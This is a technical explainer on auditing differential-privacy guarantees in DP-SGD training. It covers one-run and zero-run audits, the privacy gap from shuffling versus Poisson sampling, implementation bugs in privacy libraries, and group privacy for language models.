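Agrawal and colleagues use every score and make no guesses. They add up what each gradient canary contributes over the run and divide by √T, where T is the number of steps. If a canary was left out, its score is only noise, so it is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, in units of the clipping norm. If the canary was included, its score has mean q√T and variance σ² + q(1 − q), and is nearly normal because it is a sum over many steps.

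The auditor fits a normal distribution to each group of scores and builds a 95% confidence region for the two means and two standard deviations. Every combination in that region implies an epsilon at the chosen delta, and the auditor reports the smallest epsilon.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, T was 2,500, q was 0.0819 and σ was 2.62. Canaries included in the data should therefore score 4.10 on average, with almost the same spread as those left out. With 5,000 canaries, the audited epsilon was 6.65, or 83% of the provable epsilon of 8. Even with unlimited canaries it would reach only about 7.5, because an auditor can't tell from the total which steps used the canary, as in the estimate for linear losses from *The Last Iterate Advantage*. The remaining gap, from 7.5 to 6.65, is an allowance for sampling error.

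Agrawal and colleagues then introduced three errors into the training code, while still claiming an epsilon of 8:

| Code | True epsilon | Original one-run audit | Trade-off curves | Fitted normal distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping norm | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice the planned number of steps | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
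| Twice the stated sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

An audit detects an error here only if its bound exceeds 8. The original method detected none of the three errors, trade-off curves detected two, and the fitted distributions detected all three. Agrawal and colleagues didn't include either method by Xiang and colleagues in this comparison.

### What if faulty code breaks the normal model?

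All three errors change the size of the signal or the noise but leave the scores normally distributed. Agrawal and colleagues prove their 95% guarantee only for normal scores. An auditor looking for unknown bugs can't assume the scores are normal, and if they aren't, the bound can be too high or too low. Two calculations with the paper's CIFAR-10 settings show how.

Suppose a loading error keeps half of the training records out of every batch. The skipped records leak nothing, and the others leak as much as before, so the true epsilon is still at most 8. But half of the supposedly included canaries score like canaries that were left out. The supposedly included group's average score falls from 4.10 to 2.05, and its standard deviation rises from 2.64 to 3.33. A normal distribution with this larger spread has a much heavier upper tail than the real scores, and the fitted pair of distributions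 implies an epsilon of 9.2. With 5,000 canaries, the allowance for sampling error would probably keep the reported bound below 8. With many more, the bound would approach 9.2 and the auditor would report a privacy violation that doesn't exist, so the bound is not valid for arbitrary code.

Suppose a bug leaves one layer, containing 2% of the parameters, without noise. An attacker can read the gradients in that layer directly, so there is no meaningful privacy guarantee. But the fitted means don't change and the standard deviations fall by only 1%, so the highest epsilon that the audit could report rises from about 7.5 to 7.6. That bound is still valid, but the audit would not reveal a violation with any number of canaries. An audit based on the most extreme scores would also miss the error, because the scores without noise lie near the middle of each group.

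A histogram of the scores would show the missing noise, since about 50 of the roughly 2,500 excluded canaries would score almost exactly zero. Agrawal and colleagues compare their scores with the predicted normal distributions, and the fit is very good for correct code. Anyone using this method to look for bugs should make the same check on the code under audit. Reporting the original one-run bound alongside the new one would also help, because the original bound holds for any code, as long as the coin flips are fair and the auditor fixes the number of guesses in advance.

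### Auditing without a new training run

Even a one-run audit requires control over the training data, which outsiders don't have. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing a finished model using records known to have been in its training data (members) and others known not to have been (non-members). The members could be old public documents, and the non-members could be documents written after training or generated by another model.

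If coin flips don't decide which records are members, members and non-members may differ in ways unrelated to the model. In an example from Cebere and colleagues, every member is a book published before 2020 and every non-member is a book published after 2023. A classifier could separate them by vocabulary and topic without using the model. An ordinary one-run audit would attribute that success to leakage, even if the model's outputs did not depend on its training data. In causal inference this is called confounding, and the usual remedy is to estimate each record's propensity score, which here is the probability that a record with its features is a member.

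Their first correction subtracts the largest epsilon that features alone could produce. If every propensity score lies between 0.2 and 0.8, features alone can give odds of at most 4 to 1, which corresponds to an epsilon of ln 4, or 1.39. A one-run bound of 3 would then certify an epsilon of only 1.61 for the model. This correction is too conservative if most scores are close to 0.5.

The second correction treats each record separately. The auditor discards guesses at random, and is more likely to discard those that are easy to make from the record's features alone. In the version for trade-off functions, the auditor keeps every guess about a record with a propensity score of 0.5, a quarter of those at 0.8, and about 1% of those at 0.99. The limit on correct guesses in an ordinary one-run audit also applies to the guesses that remain, but there are fewer of them, so the bound is looser.

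Both corrections work only if the two groups overlap. If features reveal membership completely, as publication dates would in the book example, no audit of this kind is possible.

Cebere and colleagues tested the idea on a simple noisy sum whose true μ was 2/3. As they made an unrelated feature more predictive of membership, the uncorrected audit eventually gave a value above 2/3, while the corrected audits remained valid. They also obtained bounds above zero for an image classifier and a small language model, using generated examples as non-members.

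The main weakness is that the auditor has to estimate the propensity scores. If the estimates understate the difference between the groups, the audit will count the missed difference as leakage from the model. Cebere and colleagues allow for sampling error by re-estimating the scores on 600 resampled datasets, but this doesn't help if the estimator misses a feature that predicts membership. They recommend publishing the propensity model so that others can look for a better predictor of membership, which can show that the correction was too small. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the correction was large enough.

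## Does shuffling the data weaken the stated epsilon?

Shuffling can make the true epsilon several times larger than the stated one. Most training programs shuffle the data once per pass and cut it into equal batches, but the people running them usually calculate epsilon for Poisson sampling, as Abadi and colleagues did in 2016. *How to DP-fy ML* calls this mismatch common but inaccurate.

Engineers shuffle the data because it is faster than Poisson sampling, which has to fetch examples from anywhere in the dataset at every step. This is slow if the data doesn't fit in memory. Poisson sampling also produces batches of varying size. Some software, such as JAX, recompiles the training program whenever the batch size changes, and Google's TPUs work only with fixed sizes. Opacus offers Poisson sampling, but it works well only with fast random access to the data. TensorFlow Privacy includes a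 reminder that its epsilon assumes Poisson sampling.

### Why equal batches leak more

Suppose a dataset has six records and one pass consists of three batches of two. Five records each contribute −1 to their batch's sum. The target contributes +1, or 0 if a blank has replaced it. If shuffling puts the target in the second batch, the sums before noise are −2, 0, −2 with the target and −2, −1, −2 with the blank. The second batch stands out either way because every batch has exactly two records, so the attacker knows which batch to examine and only has to tell 0 from −1.

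Under Poisson sampling, each record enters a batch independently, so knowing where the other records are does not help an attacker locate the target. An attacker who subtracts the other records from each batch is left with 0, 1, 0 if the target entered only the second batch. If the target was absent, the attacker is left with 0, 0, 0, and no batch stands out. Once training adds noise, the attacker has to search every batch, and the noise in any of them can look like the target.

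With 10,000 batches, uncertainty about which batches contain a given record can lower a large epsilon by about ln 10,000, or 9.2. In the worst case, shuffling loses nearly all of that reduction.

### How large the gap can be

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified mechanism called adaptive batch linear queries. At each step, the mechanism computes one vector for each record in the batch and publishes the sum of the vectors with noise added. Each vector has length at most 1, and the rule that produces the vectors may depend on all earlier outputs. DP-SGD fits this description, with clipped gradients as the vectors.

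Their analysis covers a single pass. For shuffling, they take a dataset like the one above, where every record except the target contributes −1, and compare how often the largest sum exceeds a threshold when the target is present and when a blank replaces it. The comparison gives a lower bound on epsilon. In the table, "fixed order" means the data is never shuffled, so the attacker knows the target's batch and μ is 1/σ.

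| Batches | Delta | Noise multiplier | Poisson, at most | Shuffling, at least | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.7 | 0.61 | 6.53 | 6.65 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 | 0.092 | 0.83 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 1.96 | 10.99 | 11.00 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 | 0.031 | 0.26 | 3.6 |

With weak noise, shuffling barely lowers epsilon compared with a fixed order. With a noise multiplier of 1.3, it lowers epsilon considerably, but epsilon is still at least eight times its value under Poisson sampling.

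The gap narrows further as the noise grows. In the earlier MNIST example, with σ = 4 and 100 passes, a central limit calculation for the same kind of dataset gives an epsilon of about 1.1 if the trainer reshuffles before every pass, compared with 0.95 with Poisson sampling.

Shuffling can also be more private than Poisson sampling. Chua and colleagues prove that shuffling is never less private than a fixed order, and that for any noise level, it has a smaller delta than Poisson sampling once epsilon is large enough. One reason is that Poisson sampling uses a given record more than once in about 26% of passes, while shuffling uses it exactly once in each pass.

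### Auditing published settings

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2026), carried out the first audit of DP-SGD with shuffling. They started with a simplified mechanism that publishes noisy sums of numbers, again with every record except the target equal to −1. The attacker scores each run by a likelihood ratio:

1. For each batch, calculate how probable the published sums would be if the target were in that batch, and average over all batches.
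2. Do the same with a blank in place of the target.
3. Divide the average for the target by the average for the blank.
4. If there are several passes, multiply their ratios together.

No other score separates the two cases better. Normally the attacker would have to consider every permutation of the data, but here the other records are identical, so only the target's position matters.

Nobody has derived a trade-off function for shuffling, so the audit uses the direct and mirror inequalities, which need a huge number of runs. With 100 batches, one pass and a billion simulated runs, the audited epsilon was 4.01 at σ = 1, compared with 0.73 for Poisson sampling. The audits matched the lower bounds of Chua and colleagues given enough runs, and never exceeded them.

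They then audited 101 combinations of settings from two papers. One was the image classification work by De and colleagues, who state that they shuffled but calculated epsilon for Poisson sampling. The other was *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, by Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), whose code uses a shuffling data loader. About two-thirds of the combinations showed a substantial gap. The table gives the largest gap for each dataset.

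| Dataset | Task | Noise multiplier | Batches per pass | Passes | Claimed epsilon | Audited epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | images | 3.00 | 11 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 | images | 1.00 | 440 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 | text | 0.79 | 117 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI | text | 0.87 | 195 | 30 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Persona-Chat | text | 0.82 | 254 | 30 | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI | text | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

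These audits simulated the simplified mechanism at the published settings rather than attacking the published models. They show that the claimed epsilons are wrong as worst-case guarantees, but not that anyone could extract that much information from the actual MNLI model. Annamalai and colleagues also chose each threshold using the same scores they used to compute the bound, which could explain the small gap for CIFAR-10 but not the other gaps. If anything, the largest figures may be too low, because even a perfect attack could certify a lower bound on epsilon of only about 14 or 15 with their ten million runs.

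### What the attacker has to control

Annamalai and colleagues also audited real DP-SGD, training small networks on 10,000 records for one pass, up to a million times per setting. All three of their attackers see every step and insert the target's gradient, but they differ in their control over the other records:

- The target-canary attacker leaves the other gradients alone.
- The partially informed attacker also changes one gradient in every batch that contains neither the target nor its blank, making it the exact opposite of the target's.
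- The worst-case attacker controls every gradient.

On Fashion-MNIST with batches of 100 and a claimed epsilon of 1, the audited epsilon was 3.46 for the partially informed attacker and 4.06 for the worst-case attacker. For the target-canary attacker, it stayed below the claimed epsilon in every setting. With batches of 1,000, the partially informed attacker produced only small gaps between the audited and claimed epsilon, which Annamalai and colleagues attribute mainly to interference from the other gradients.

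The 3.46 is weak evidence about ordinary data. The partially informed attacker artificially marks the target's batch by using a gradient that changes according to whether the target is in the same batch. A real record's gradient does not change this way. Marking the batch this way would also reveal it under Poisson sampling. Annamalai and colleagues describe this attacker as a hypothetical middle ground. The worst-case result is more convincing, because a dataset of records whose gradients all oppose the target's would produce the same signal.

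The low results for the target-canary attacker fit the theory. If the other gradients barely overlap with the target's, equal batch sizes don't reveal the target's position, and shuffling should leak about as much as Poisson sampling. The extra leakage seems to occur only when many records have gradients that oppose the target's. An epsilon is supposed to hold for every dataset, including datasets like this, which may be rare in practice.

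### Incomplete shuffling

Some programs shuffle only part of the data at a time because the whole dataset doesn't fit in memory. Others split the data into batches before shuffling the batches, so the same records always stay together. Annamalai and colleagues searched public code on GitHub and found about 290 files that batch before shuffling, compared with 10,800 that shuffle first. These files were for training without privacy, so the search shows that the mistake is easy to make but doesn't show that any private model was trained with it.

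They audited both variants on Purchase-100 with 10,000 records and batches of 100. The first two columns of results are for a partially informed attacker, and the last is for a worst-case attacker.

| Claimed epsilon | Full shuffle | Shuffle within blocks of 1,000 | Batch, then shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 1.12 | 1.86 |
| 0.4 | 1.80 | 2.51 | 3.06 |

Shuffling records only within blocks confines the target record to a few known batches. Forming the batches first and then shuffling their order is worse for privacy, because the target always shares a batch with the same records. The attacker can give those records one gradient and all other records the opposite one, then identify the target's batch wherever it appears in the order.

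TensorFlow's shuffle function works differently from the blocks in this audit. It keeps a buffer of records, returns one at random, and replaces it with the next record in the file. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, point out that this procedure needs its own privacy analysis when the buffer is smaller than the dataset.

### Poisson sampling with fixed-size batches

The most direct remedy is to make the program sample batches the way the accountant assumes. *Scalable DP-SGD* shows how to do this for data too large for memory. The program draws a list of batch numbers for each example, and a distributed system then groups the examples by batch. To keep batch sizes fixed, the program sets a maximum somewhat above the expected size. It fills smaller batches with zero-weight dummy examples and randomly drops examples from larger ones.

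Dropping examples slightly changes the sampling, so the privacy analysis adds a small amount to delta:

T · (1 + e^ε) · P[batch exceeds the maximum],

where T is the number of steps. Chua and colleagues choose the maximum so that this term uses at most 0.001% of the permitted delta. An expected batch of 1,024 then needs a maximum of 1,328, or 30% more slots, while 262,144 needs only 1.7% more. Processing the dummy examples takes computing time, so the overhead matters mostly for small batches. They did not compare overall training times with those of shuffling.

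They trained a network to predict clicks on 46 million online adverts. At the same noise level, Poisson sampling and shuffling gave similar accuracy under DP-SGD. At an epsilon of 5, Poisson sampling did better, even though they used the least noise for shuffling that their lower bound allowed, and it may need more. Shuffling did slightly better at high epsilons, where it needs less noise than Poisson sampling.

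When trained without privacy, models were less accurate with Poisson sampling than with shuffling. One likely reason is that Poisson sampling leaves out about 37% of the examples in a single pass. After the equivalent of five passes, that share falls to 0.7%.

### Balls-and-bins sampling

Another remedy keeps the advantage of using every example once per pass. In *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) put each example in one batch chosen uniformly at random, independently of the other examples. Batch sizes vary, so an adversary can no longer work out the target's position from the other records. A program that already shuffles only needs to cut the shuffled data into batches of random sizes, drawn from suitable binomial distributions. It can then pad and truncate those batches as above.

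The worst case for one pass of balls-and-bins sampling is known exactly. The attacker has to distinguish T independent noise values from T such values with 1 added to one of them at random. Balls-and-bins sampling is therefore always at least as private as shuffling. It is also more private than Poisson sampling at large epsilons, though neither of these two is better in every case.

In tests on two advertising datasets, Chua and colleagues found that all three sampling methods gave similar accuracy at practical noise levels. Balls-and-bins sampling usually gave a lower delta than Poisson sampling for the same epsilon.

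The worst case is hard to turn into a number. Chua and colleagues estimate delta by simulation and report an upper limit that has a 0.1% chance of being too low. This is weaker than an ordinary proof, and it complicates finding the noise needed for a chosen epsilon. Later work has proved bounds, including some that Feldman and Shenfeld (2025) derived from the analysis of Poisson sampling and from Rényi DP.

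van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, give a formula simple enough to evaluate by hand, but it is very cautious. For one pass at σ = 1, it needs about 1.14 million batches to guarantee that no attacker's true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by more than one percentage point. Its leading term, which closely matches their exact calculations, suggests that about 2,700 batches would be enough.

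*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* proves that one shuffled pass leaks substantially if the noise multiplier σ is below 1/√(2 ln T), which is 0.23 for T = 10,000 batches. The same limit applies to balls-and-bins sampling, and the paper gives a slightly weaker one for Poisson sampling.

### Which schemes have a tight analysis?

| How the program forms batches | State of the privacy analysis |
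|---|---|
| Fixed order | Exact formula |
| Poisson sampling | Numerical accountants, accurate to any useful precision |
| Balls-and-bins | Exact worst case for one pass; epsilon from simulation or proven bounds |
| Full shuffle, once or before every pass | Lower bounds, and upper bounds that are often loose |
| Shuffle through a small buffer | No tight analysis |

Chua and colleagues conjecture that their dataset of opposing records is the worst case for shuffling. A proof would make an accurate privacy accountant possible, but the only evidence so far is that nobody has found a worse dataset. General theorems about shuffling give upper bounds on epsilon, but in the advertising experiments Chua and colleagues found these bounds no better than the fixed-order formula for batches of 2,048 or more.

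A trainer who has already shuffled the data can always report the epsilon for a fixed order, because shuffling never makes privacy worse. In the MNIST example, that epsilon is about 13, the figure given earlier for an attacker who knows which steps used the record, but the true value may be close to 1.1.

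## Which implementation errors make the stated epsilon false?

Trainers who shuffle usually know that their program departs from the proof. A coding error can do more damage and still go unnoticed, because the program still trains a model and reports a small epsilon. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) reports such an error in the published code for Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD whose inventors claimed 98.9% accuracy on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.21, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

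Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one canary, a mislabelled test image with a checkerboard pattern in the corner. Their attack guessed that a model had been trained on the canary if its error on the canary fell below a threshold. It made this guess for 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and 174 of those trained without it. After allowing for chance, the true positive rate is at least 4.49% and the false positive rate at most 0.274%, so the direct inequality puts epsilon above 2.79. The chance that this bound is wrong is below one in ten billion. They chose the canary and the threshold using separate models, so selection bias does not affect the result. They estimate that 1,000 models and about eight hours on one GPU would have been enough to refute the claimed epsilon of 0.21 at 99% confidence.

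The cause was a division by the batch size in the wrong place. In each layer, Backpropagation Clipping clips an example's input to length C₁ and the error signal coming back through the network to length C₂, rather than clipping the finished gradient. The example's gradient for that layer therefore has length at most C₁C₂. The usual loss function averages over the batch, which divides every error signal by the batch size before clipping. But the code set the noise using C₁C₂ divided by the batch size, which would be correct only if the averaging came after clipping. With batches of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times too weak, and the true epsilon is probably far above 2.79.

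Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. They suggest a quick test: if one example can change the batch gradient by at most s, then the gradient of a batch of B examples cannot be longer than B·s. The faulty code fails this test. The inventors accepted the finding and increased the noise, which made the model considerably less accurate.

### Errors that looser audits miss

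A loose audit catches only large errors. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues planted three errors in DP-SGD code for CIFAR-10 and looked for them with their step-by-step audit. The stated epsilon was 1.27 for every version.

| Planted error | Gaussian conversion | Direct and mirror inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping the average gradient instead of each example's | Found, epsilon above 35 | Found, epsilon below 10 |
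| Drawing the noise from only 100 random seeds | Found | Missed |
| Adding too little noise | Found at a true epsilon of 1.57 | Missed even at 2.17 |

The first error removes nearly all protection, because one very large gradient can then reverse the average. Every method detected the error, but someone who saw only a bound below 10 might think some privacy remained.

In the second, a seed determines all the "random" numbers that follow it, so there are only 100 possible noise vectors. An attacker who knows the program can generate all of them and subtract each in turn. An official DP-SGD example for the JAX software once contained a related error, reusing a seed for different groups of parameters. If two groups get the same noise, subtracting one update from the other cancels the noise.

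The third error is easy to make when training runs on several machines, for example if the program adds noise to each machine's average before combining the averages.

The direct inequalities missed the last two errors because they are loose. In the audit of correct code, they gave a lower bound of only 1.37 when the provable epsilon was 4, so a program claiming 1.27 could have a true epsilon of nearly 4 without being flagged. The violations found with the Gaussian conversion are valid even if the faulty code's noise is not normal, because a claim about one noisy step is a claim about a particular μ. The figure of 35, however, assumes normal noise.

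### Where programs go wrong

| Fault | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wrong sensitivity | One record can change a result by more than the program assumes |
| Clipping in the wrong place | The program averages first, so the limit no longer applies to each example |
| Wrong noise | The noise is too small, repeats itself or is missing |
| Wrong accounting | The accountant describes a different procedure, or leaves out a step |
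| Data-dependent steps | Code outside the noisy steps makes a choice based on private data |
| Number formats | Rounding or invalid values defeat the noise or the clipping |

Shuffling batches is one accounting fault, and another is filling every batch with a fixed number of randomly chosen records while the accountant assumes Poisson sampling. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) compares the two sampling methods for 10,000 steps at a sampling rate of 0.001 and a noise multiplier of 0.8. At δ = 10⁻⁵, epsilon is 0.80 with Poisson sampling and 12.98 with fixed-size batches. When the target record enters a fixed-size batch, it replaces another record, so the sum of clipped gradients can shift by 2C instead of C. With this little noise, doubling the shift far more than doubles epsilon.

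Lebeda and colleagues also warn against assuming that the worst pair of datasets for one step is still the worst after many steps, an assumption built into some privacy accountants. They give a counterexample with Laplace noise but conjecture that the assumption holds for the Gaussian noise used in DP-SGD.

Rounding can make the stated epsilon false because the proof is for noise that can take any real value, while a computer stores only a limited number of digits. Adding noise to one sum can then produce values that are impossible for a neighbouring sum, and the last digits of the output can reveal which sum was used. Mironov described an attack of this kind on Laplace noise in 2012. Most of the audits described so far would not detect this problem, since their scores hardly depend on the last digits.

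### Running the code twice with the same randomness

Statistical audits need many observations and don't show which line of code is at fault. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, look inside the program instead. In a correct program, private data affects the result only through a few functions that add noise. Everything else should behave identically on neighbouring datasets. Their method, Re:cord-play, checks this in three steps:

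1. Run the program on one dataset. At every call to a noise-adding function, record the settings, the input, the output and the state of the random number generator.
2. Run it on a neighbouring dataset. At every such call, record the new input but return the output from the first run.
3. Compare the records. Both runs should make the same calls in the same order with the same settings, and the inputs should differ by no more than the program declares.

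Reusing the old outputs makes the comparison possible. Otherwise, the two models would differ after the first step, and so would every later gradient. With the outputs frozen, both runs have the same parameters throughout, so the two clipped sums should differ only by the target's clipped gradient, which has norm at most C. A larger difference means something is wrong.

In the paper's example, a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise, but declares that one record can change the result by at most 1. On datasets of three and four records, the noise function receives 6 and 8. This difference of 2 exceeds the declared limit, so two runs are enough to detect the error and identify the faulty call. Developers can also mark other values, such as the number of steps, that must not depend on the data.

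If the developers do not trust a noise function, a second version of the method runs the function many times on the two recorded inputs, statistically estimates its privacy leakage, and passes the estimate to a privacy accountant.

### Thirteen violations in twelve libraries

Cebere and colleagues report 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. Their summary table marks only 12 faults, and one of those does no harm to privacy: the accountant in SmartNoise SQL leaves out a logarithm and so reports more privacy loss than necessary. The others are real leaks:

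| Library | Task | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Covariance | Limits extreme values, then computes the result from the original data |
| Diffprivlib | Linear regression | Sets the noise from a feature's lower limit and ignores the upper one |
| Diffprivlib | Logistic regression | Reads the list of classes from the data, which reveals whether a rare class occurs |
| Private-PGM | Synthetic data (JAM) | Underestimates how far one record can change a score |
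| Synthcity | Synthetic data (PrivBayes) | Adds no noise at one setting, and makes a choice using a private value |
| dpmm | Synthetic data (PrivBayes and AIM) | Infers the range of possible values from the data |
| MOSTLY AI | Synthetic data | Spends the privacy budget twice but counts it once, and makes choices using private counts |
| Opacus | DP-SGD | Divides by a batch size computed from the size of the dataset |

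Only the last row concerns DP-SGD, but the other mistakes could occur in any private training program. The original research code for JAM has the right value, so someone seems to have introduced the error when moving the code to a new package. Cebere and colleagues found no violations in JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy, PipelineDP, OpenDP or Google's clustering code.

They also fed infinite and invalid values (NaN, or "not a number") to several libraries. Ordinary comparisons with NaN come out false, so a test for whether a number exceeds its limit lets NaN through. The final output may then become NaN too, which reveals that the record was in the data. Opacus mishandled both kinds of input. Of the libraries they tested this way, only Google's handled them consistently.

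A clean result is much weaker evidence than a reported fault. The test covers only the datasets and code paths it used, so it will probably miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Developers must mark by hand the values that should stay constant, and may forget one. The method also needs control of the random number generator, which rules out some hardware sources of randomness and makes distributed systems difficult to test. Finally, it assumes that the accountant uses the program's actual sampling scheme, so a program that shuffles its data could pass even if the accountant computes epsilon for Poisson sampling.

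### A divisor that reveals the size of the dataset

The fault in Opacus is that it uses the number of records, which is private under add-or-remove adjacency because neighbouring datasets differ in size. By default, the library multiplies this number by the sampling rate to get the expected batch size, then divides the noisy gradient sum by the result. In an earlier bug report, the accountant's epsilon for a small dataset was about 1.2, but an audit found about 2.5. The report showed no such gap for large datasets.

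*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) turned this into a general objection. The standard proof covers the noisy sum, but most programs divide that sum before using it to update the model. Chua and colleagues, for instance, mention that such rescaling is common but analyse the undivided sum. Wang and colleagues argue that the usual epsilon can be false if the divisor depends on the data.

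Suppose two datasets have N and N + 1 records, and every step uses every record (q = 1). After the division, the noise on each parameter has standard deviation σC/N for the smaller dataset and σC/(N + 1) for the larger. An attacker who knows the gradients can subtract them to isolate the noise. The attacker can learn almost nothing about the standard deviation from one noise value, but a model with d parameters provides d values from which to estimate it.

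The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio, measures how much they reveal. For two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations in the ratio r, it is

½(r² − 1 − ln r²)

per parameter. Here r = N/(N + 1), so r² is about 1 − 2/N and the divergence is about 1/N². For all d parameters, one step therefore has a divergence of about

d/N².

When d and N are large, this matches Gaussian DP with μ = √(2d)/N. Adding more noise doesn't help, because the noise multiplier and the clipping norm cancel out. Random batches don't help either, because the extra record changes the divisor at every step, even when it isn't in the batch.

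Suppose N = 4, d = 100 and σ = 10. The attacker averages the squares of the 100 noise values, in units that make the expected average 1 for four records. For five records it is 0.64. These averages vary by chance with standard deviations of about 0.14 and 0.09, so a threshold of 0.78 separates the two cases with an error rate of roughly 6% either way. According to the standard analysis, μ is 0.1 and no attack can get both error rates below 48%. (With so few records, d/N² is only a rough guide. It gives 6.25, while the exact divergence is 4.3 or 5.8, depending on the direction.)

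Wang and colleagues confirmed the effect on this scale in audits. They tested single steps with σ = 10 on datasets of two to six records, using 10,000 trials per setting and 95% confidence. Leakage rose with the number of parameters, generally fell with the number of records, and exceeded the standard guarantee. The same happened with four published training methods on four or five images from standard collections. For three of these methods, they rebuilt the code with an older version of Opacus whose divisor matched the published description.

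### Does it matter for real datasets?

Real training sets are much larger than four images, but the audit is too slow for large datasets, so Wang and colleagues plot theoretical curves for those. They describe the guarantee for three of the four methods on the full MNIST set as noticeably weaker than claimed, which seems exaggerated for a single step. With 60,000 records and the 26,010 parameters of their smaller network, μ is 0.0038, and the best attack is still wrong 49.9% of the time.

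The objection is stronger over a long run because the squares of the μ values add up. In the earlier MNIST example, 10,000 steps would bring the leak from the divisor to μ = 0.38 for a network of that size, while the leaks that the standard analysis counts total only μ = 0.25. Together they give μ = 0.46 and an epsilon of about 1.8, instead of 0.94.

This calculation works only if the attacker sees every step and can remove the gradients exactly. The simplest case is a dataset whose gradients are all zero, like the one in the strongest attack of 2021, because each update is then pure noise. Wang and colleagues prove a violation only for a sampling rate of q = 1, though they also found violations at lower rates when they audited tiny datasets. The sampling rate makes no difference when all the gradients are zero, so this case extends the proof to every rate.

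Recent versions of Opacus round the expected batch size down to a whole number. (The paper's text says that this began with version 1.5, but its table says 1.0.) Rounding removes the leak for most pairs of neighbours, because both get the same divisor. But if one extra record raises the result to the next whole number, the leak becomes much larger, with the rounded batch size replacing N in the formula. Wang and colleagues give the example of 140,199 and 140,200 records at a sampling rate of 0.005, which result in divisors of 700 and 701.

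The MNIST example is also at such an edge, because a hundredth of 60,000 is exactly 600 and removing one record makes the divisor round down to 599. For the smaller network, μ is then 0.38 after one step and 3.8 after 100 steps, when the attacker is wrong only about 3% of the time. Trainers commonly choose a batch size that divides the dataset evenly, which is the worst case for this error.

### The case for a fixed divisor

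The trainer can write a fixed number, such as 600, into the program and divide by it whatever the size of the dataset. Dividing by a constant is post-processing, so the standard epsilon holds exactly. Wang and colleagues accept in their appendix that the standard guarantee applies whenever both neighboring datasets have the same divisor. Lebeda and colleagues had already pointed out that analyses usually treat the expected batch size as public, but that a program that computes it from the true size of the dataset violates the add-or-remove definition of differential privacy. They suggest using a private estimate of the size instead, which they call "only a small detail" under Poisson sampling.

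The standard analysis is correct for DP-SGD with an averaged gradient if the divisor is fixed. Alternatively, a trainer can declare the size of the dataset public, or report epsilon for the zero-out or replacement relation, under which neighbouring datasets have the same size.

The reply doesn't make the stated epsilon true for programs that compute the divisor from the data but report an add-or-remove epsilon. For Opacus in its default setting, the reply describes a repair, and until someone makes that repair, the stated epsilon is false for some pairs of datasets. Opacus also has a setting that avoids the problem by leaving the sum undivided. The reply also doesn't cover programs that divide by the actual size of each batch, which McMahan and colleagues warned in 2018 against releasing without noise. That variant may leak little in practice, since batch sizes vary at random anyway. For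 the one such method that Wang and colleagues examined, the curve for the full MNIST set stayed close to the claimed guarantee.

The divisor can reveal whether the dataset had 60,000 records or 59,999. An attacker who already knows 59,999 of the records can then work out whether the last person took part, which an add-or-remove guarantee is supposed to hide. The divisor reveals nothing about what the records contain, and many trainers publish the count themselves. Cebere and colleagues recommend that libraries ask the user to state the size of the dataset or, if it isn't public, release it with noise and account for the privacy loss.

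## What have audits found in language models and federated learning?

Most of the audits so far attacked image classifiers, where one record is one photograph. Text has no natural equivalent, so a trainer can define a record as one sequence (a fixed-length run of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads), one document, or everything one user wrote. The meaning of an epsilon of 2 depends on which definition the trainer uses.

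A sequence-level guarantee limits what the model reveals about any single sequence. It gives weaker protection to a fact that appears in several sequences, and weaker still to a person who wrote hundreds of sequences. Under user-level differential privacy, neighbouring datasets differ by all of one user's data, so the guarantee covers a repeated secret if it appears only in that user's data.

### A fact that appears several times

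The group privacy bound gives the guarantee for k records together. If training is (ε, δ)-private for one record, then for k records epsilon is at most kε and delta is at most

δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Suppose someone's home address appears in k training sequences, and each sequence has the guarantee of VaultGemma, a language model that Google released in 2025, with ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰:

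| Sequences with the address | Epsilon | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 7 | 14 | 0.00002 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 26 | above 1 (no guarantee) |

If an attacker initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the address was in the data, the bound limits that estimate to about 7% if the address appears once and 36% if it appears twice. With seven appearances, the bound allows near certainty.

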